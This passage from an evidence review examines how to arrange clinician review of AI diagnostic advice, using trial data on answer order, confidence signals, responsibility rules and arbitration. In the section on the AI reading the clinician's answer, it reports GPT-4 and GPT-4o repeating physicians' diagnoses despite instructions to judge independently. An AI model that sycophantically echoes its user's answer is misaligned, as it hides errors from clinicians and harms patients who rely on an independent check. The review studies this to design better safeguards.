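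The hospital could check all the changed decisions and a random sample of the unchanged ones, rather than every case. Suppose a review changes 300 of 10,000 decisions, and later tests show that 180 changes corrected an error, 60 made a right answer wrong and 60 replaced one wrong answer with another. If 450 of 500 sampled unchanged decisions prove right, about 8,730 of the 9,700 unchanged decisions were right and 970 were wrong. Then *h* is 60 / (60 + 8,730), or 0.7%, and *b* is 180 / (180 + 60 + 970), or 15%. Checking these 800 cases would be enough to estimate both rates, provided that the hospital follows the patients whose warnings it dismissed as carefully as those it treated.

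## Trials of different ways to arrange the review

A hospital that finds too many harmful switches in its records can change the order of the opinions, the form of the AI's advice, or the rules about who decides. Anything that makes clinicians more reluctant to switch should lower *h*, but it will usually lower *b* too. Trials therefore need to measure the effect both when the advice is right and when it is wrong, but few trials measure both.

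### Who answers first

Having clinicians commit to a judgment before they see the AI's should lower *h* by protecting right answers from wrong advice. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared this order with seeing the AI's answer first. The trial gave 70 American physicians an hour for up to six written cases. Twenty-seven saw the diagnoses and next steps proposed by a customised GPT-4 before giving their own. The other 43 answered first, pasted the case and their answers into the system, read its analysis and could then revise their answers. The system could also show where the physician and the AI agreed and disagreed, and briefly critique each diagnosis.

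| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians' first answers, without AI | 75% |
| Physicians who answered first, after seeing the AI's analysis | 82% |
| Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The abstract reports that the AI alone scored 90%, which appears to be a median. The two orders differed by three percentage points overall, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to 7.6, so neither was clearly better. But on the final diagnosis and next steps alone, physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher, a statistically significant difference.

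Everett and colleagues also report how scores for the diagnosis and next steps, out of four points per case, changed for the physicians who answered first. The score rose in 52 cases, by 102 points in total, and fell in 12 cases, by 13 points. Graders gave partial credit, so a lost point is not quite a harmful switch, but the counts allow rough equivalents of *b* and *h*. Sixty-one of the 146 cases had full marks at the start, so the score rose in about 61% of the cases where it could. At least eight cases started with no points, so between 61 and 138 cases could lose points, and between 9% and 20% of them did.

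An earlier experiment, *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), shows more directly how committing first affects responses to right and wrong advice. Nineteen veterinary radiologists each checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's assessment from the start, and eight gave provisional answers before seeing it. Those eight rarely switched in either direction, changing only 70 of their 10,560 answers. About 90% of their final answers were right, so *h* was at most about 1% and *b* at most about 7%.

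On the findings where radiologists usually agree, and where the right answer is therefore most certain, accuracy was as follows:

| | AI shown from the start | AI shown after a provisional answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 96% | 94% |
| AI wrong | 62% | 66% |

Answering first lowered accuracy by two points when the AI was right and raised it by four when the AI was wrong. At those rates, it would improve overall accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than a third of the time, and this AI was wrong on 6% of all findings. The differences are small compared with their margins of error, but they show why an arrangement can reduce automation bias without improving overall accuracy.

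Committing to a judgment before seeing the AI's does not always make people more resistant to its advice. The hormone specialists who diagnosed cases before reading PULSE's output ended up agreeing with it more than did the physicians who saw it from the start. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three "cognitive forcing" steps, meant to interrupt automatic acceptance of advice, failed to reduce the AI's influence on psychiatric assessments of violence risk.

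The way the AI argues may affect how often people follow its wrong advice. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), some people answered first and then read why their choice was worse than the AI's. They followed wrong advice about as often as people who read an ordinary explanation without answering first. The researchers suggest that an explanation aimed at a person's own answer is especially persuasive. Everett and colleagues' system also criticised the physician's answers, which may have undone some of the protection that answering first was meant to give.

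### When the AI reads the clinician's answer

Asking physicians to answer first created a different problem in Everett and colleagues' trial. The system received the physician's answers together with the case, and although its instructions were to analyse the case independently before considering them, it often repeated them. In a sample of 29 cases from each group, the researchers compared the AI's analysis with what physicians had written before seeing it:

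| The AI's "independent" analysis included | AI had not seen the physician's answers | AI had seen them |
|---|---|---|
| All of the physician's diagnoses | 3% | 48% |
| All of the physician's next steps | 24% | 52% |

Lopez and colleagues found a larger shift when they reanalysed this trial's data with GPT-4o. The share of runs in which the AI and the clinician had at least three diagnoses in common rose from 8.3% to 79.4% once the AI had seen the clinician's list. For next steps, it rose from 12.6% to 75.2%.

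An AI that repeats the physician's mistake can't correct it, so this should lower *b*. It also makes the two orders harder to compare. Physicians who saw the AI first got an analysis that their own answers hadn't influenced, whereas those who answered first often got part of their own list back. The AI-first group's better decisions may therefore have come from better advice rather than from the order itself.

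Neither group combined an independent physician with an independent AI. Software could do this by storing the AI's analysis before showing it the physician's answer. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* proposes recording both opinions before either party sees the other's, but presents this as a hypothesis to test. Withholding the clinician's answer removes the source of the influence, while prompts that state the clinician's uncertainty restore only part of the AI's independence.

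### Signals about when to doubt the AI

Other changes are meant to make clinicians sceptical in the right cases, which would lower *h* more than *b*. Qazi and colleagues' follow-up to the Pakistani trial of planted errors, a randomised trial with 72 AI-trained physicians, tested reminders of the AI's average accuracy and colour-coded confidence. The reminders are the same for every case, so they mainly change how willing clinicians are to switch at all, whereas a colour can mark particular cases as doubtful.

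Like the confidence rules above, a red label that makes clinicians reject advice raises accuracy only if it prevents more harmful switches than beneficial ones. An overconfident AI, like the system in the limb X-ray study, would often leave its errors unlabelled.

General warnings may help too. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) report three experiments, set in a medical context, in which warnings reduced how much people adopted an AI's bias. A hospital would also need to know how much good advice clinicians reject after the same warning.

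Signals probably work best when they make checking easier. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task alone. A red label is easy to read but doesn't show a clinician what to check.

### Responsibility at the moment of disagreement

Making clinicians feel responsible could encourage them to check advice before they follow it, which should lower *h* and might raise *b*. *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (Liu and Wu, 2026) tested this with physicians in China. For each of ten written cases based on medical licensing questions, physicians made a diagnosis, then saw a diagnosis and reasons from GPT-5.2. They could revise their diagnosis if it differed from GPT-5.2's, and otherwise moved on to the next case.

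The researchers assigned physicians at random to one of four rules. The control group saw no statement about responsibility. A second group read that the physician was fully responsible, and a third that responsibility was shared equally with the AI's developers. Under the "dynamic" rule, the system raised the physician's accountability at the point where the physician and the AI disagreed. After excluding nine people who failed attention checks, Liu and Wu had 24 physicians and 240 diagnoses in each group:

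| Rule | Right final diagnoses, of 240 | Accuracy | Difference from control, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 142 | 59.2% | |
| Physician fully responsible | 143 | 59.6% | +0.4 (−8.9 to 9.8) |
| Equal responsibility | 119 | 49.6% | −9.6 (−19.9 to 0.7) |
| Dynamic | 172 | 71.7% | +12.5 (4.3 to 20.7) |

The gain under the dynamic rule was large, about 0.9 standard deviations. Full responsibility made almost no difference, much like the accuracy bonus that Agarwal and colleagues offered radiologists.

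Liu and Wu don't separate harmful switches from beneficial ones, but their results show why the distinction matters. Physicians under the equal and dynamic rules revised their diagnoses at similar rates, and more often than the other two groups. Accuracy before the advice did not differ significantly between groups, yet the dynamic group finished with 53 more right answers than the equal-responsibility group. If these two groups started with the same accuracy, the dynamic group must have had a higher *b*, a lower *h* or both, a difference that a hospital would miss if it tracked only how often its doctors changed their minds.

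The reason for the difference is less clear. Liu and Wu credit the timing of the reminder, but all three groups with a responsibility rule also saw a prompt matching their rule before giving a final answer, so the wording could matter as much as the timing. The fall in accuracy under equal responsibility is also hard to explain. If GPT-5.2 was usually right on these licensing questions, physicians who accepted its advice more often should have become more accurate. Liu and Wu don't report the AI's accuracy, and the fall could be due to chance.

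The physicians in the experiment faced no patients or lawsuits, and they knew which rule applied to them. Liu and Wu also expect that repeated reminders might lose their effect through alert fatigue. In a clinic where the AI disagrees with a doctor several times a day, the doctor could soon start dismissing the reminder out of habit.

### Information in place of recommendations

An AI system can also help people gather information without recommending a decision. With no recommendation to adopt, people might make fewer harmful switches, but they might also miss some corrections. *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 32 professional pilots, who had to choose an airport for an unplanned landing in a simulated Airbus A320.

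One version of the system recommended up to three airports once an emergency began. Another, called continuous support, highlighted possible problems at nearby airports throughout the flight but never recommended one. A third version combined the two, and the fourth listed the same airport information without AI. In one of the three scenarios, the researchers deliberately included a weakness in the advice. Hamburg airport had closed, and the system ranked Hanover first without taking into account the many other diverted aircraft that would also be heading there.

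| Version | Pilots who chose Hanover without considering traffic |
|---|---|
| No AI | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 |
| Continuous support | 4 of 8 |
| Both | 3 of 8 |

Significantly more pilots made the flawed choice with recommendations than with no AI. The evidence that continuous support is safer than recommendations is much weaker, because a gap as large as six against four would arise by chance about 30% of the time. The AI wasn't the only influence, since pilots could ask about the airline's preferences, which also included Hanover.

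Continuous support could also mislead pilots. The system marked slightly wet runways in red at some of the better airports, including Berlin. Pilots said the runways were fine, but several found the red hard to ignore, and one said it had made him lean towards Hanover. A system that chooses what to highlight is giving advice, even if it never names an airport.

The experiment can't show whether continuous support makes pilots lose the benefit of good advice. In the other two scenarios, 30 and 31 of the 32 pilots chose the same airport with or without AI, so there were almost no errors to correct. In a medical emergency, pilots with both continuous support and recommendations decided 82 seconds faster than those with recommendations alone, although the difference was only borderline significant. Many of the pilots with both had already picked a suitable airport during the normal flight, and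 the recommendation confirmed their choice.

Two later papers, *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025, by the same research group) and *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (2025), describe this result as showing that continuous support reduces overreliance, but eight pilots per group are too few to establish that.

Recommendations did better in the most similar later medical study, *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025). In it, 35 clinicians watched timed videos of injured children and decided whether each child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. A running summary of the patient's condition did not significantly improve their decisions. A summary followed by a recommendation did, raising the odds of a correct decision by 80% compared with no support, although only three-quarters of the recommendations were right. The effects of the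 two kinds of support did not differ significantly.

Some clinicians had answered before the recommendation appeared, so their switches can be counted. They corrected 15 of 66 wrong answers (23%) after correct advice and abandoned 2 of 31 correct answers (6%) after wrong advice. They also abandoned some correct answers after correct advice, but the published breakdown adds up to three fewer than the stated total, so the number could be 3 or 15.

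In 134 of 408 decisions, clinicians had answered and moved on before the delayed recommendation appeared. An emergency team that delays advice to protect its independent judgment might therefore lose much of the advice's benefit.

AI can also give advice while a doctor is still questioning the patient. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians who received live suggestions had the right diagnosis among their top three in 75% of consultations, compared with 65% without AI. This comparison doesn't show whether live suggestions work better than a single recommendation at the end.

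### One procedure worked through

Suppose a hospital combines the more promising of these ideas. The clinician and the AI each record a judgment without seeing the other's. If they agree, the case closes. If they disagree, the clinician sees the AI's judgment and may change their own, but has to write down a reason. If they still disagree, another person decides.

*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* did not test this procedure, but its data allow an estimate of what each step might do. Clinicians diagnosed ear images before and after seeing an AI's diagnosis, 1,300 times in all. After seeing it, they corrected 384 wrong answers and changed 46 right ones to wrong ones.

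The clinician's first answer matched the AI's in 801 assessments. These included 33 of the 46 harmful switches, in which a clinician abandoned a correct answer that the AI had supported. These switches may have been ordinary second thoughts, like the 15 in the hoarseness study. Closing each case once the clinician and AI agreed would have prevented all 33. At most five of the 384 corrections would have been lost, because the other 379 came from clinicians who accepted the AI's diagnosis after disagreeing with it.

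**Asking for a reason.** In the 499 disagreements, clinicians made 379 corrections and only 13 harmful switches. If having to write a reason discouraged just 4% of the corrections, about 15, the loss would outweigh the benefit of preventing all 13 harmful switches. With an AI this good, the requirement could easily do more harm than good. It makes more sense where the AI is often wrong in disagreements and a clinician who looks for a reason is likely to notice the error.

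The hospital should also not require reasons only when clinicians reject the AI. That would make agreeing easier, as in the thyroid example, where overriding the tool meant extra documentation. Requiring a reason for any change instead makes it easier to keep the first judgment. Clinicians may resent either rule. Mastrianni and colleagues cite a study in which ophthalmologists disliked safeguards that added steps such as justifying their decisions.

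**Sending remaining disagreements to a third reader.** Clinicians rejected the AI's diagnosis in 104 assessments (8% of the total). Their final answers were right in only 33 of these, so a third reader could have corrected up to 71 errors. The third reader could also make some of the corrections that asking for a reason had discouraged.

The referral should be automatic, because radiologists in Fogliato and colleagues' experiment who had given a provisional answer were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. It is less clear whether the third reader should know which opinion came from the AI. Hiding the source might prevent prejudice, but in Sossavi and colleagues' mammogram study, disclosing the first reader's identity helped the second readers.

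The evidence for the steps varies:

| Step | Evidence | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician records a judgment first | Tested, with mixed effects on accuracy | From no extra time to about 90 seconds per case |
| AI records a judgment without seeing the clinician's | Researchers have measured the influence it would prevent, but have not tested the complete arrangement | Little clinician time |
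| Agreed cases close | Part of Liu and Wu's procedure, but not tested against an alternative | Errors that both parties make go unnoticed |
| Clinician gives a reason for a change | Inferred | Writing time and some lost corrections |
| Third person settles what remains | Tested in breast screening, but not after the other steps | Another reading for each remaining disagreement |

Reviews of the field recommend parts of this procedure. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* advises recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision. *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes*, a review of AI in cancer pathology, lists independent first readings and recorded overrides among the designs researchers have tested.

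The time estimates come from two very different tasks. In Fogliato and colleagues' experiment, answering first added no measurable time per X-ray. Everett and colleagues' physicians took an average of 631 seconds per case when the AI went first and 688 when they answered first. The gap grew to 92 seconds after the researchers excluded six participants who had not followed the instructions. Over 1,000 such cases, answering first would add between 16 and 26 hours. Sending 8% of the cases to a third physician for about ten and a half minutes each would add another 14 hours. Together, these steps would increase physician time by about 17% to 23%, not counting the time spent writing reasons.

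In breast screening, the increase in arbitrations from using AI varies widely. Sossavi and colleagues cite one trial in which replacing a reader with AI increased arbitrations by 38% and another evaluation in which the increase was 11%. Warren and colleagues found an increase of 53%. A programme can reduce arbitrations by making the AI's recall threshold stricter, but it may then miss more cancers. When there is no time for a third opinion, a fixed rule about whose judgment takes precedence, like the one for collision warnings in aircraft, may be the only practical choice.

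A third reader also never sees the cases in which the clinician and the AI make the same error. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* notes this limit for arbitration in eye screening. The hospital would therefore also have to check a random sample of the cases on which the two agree.
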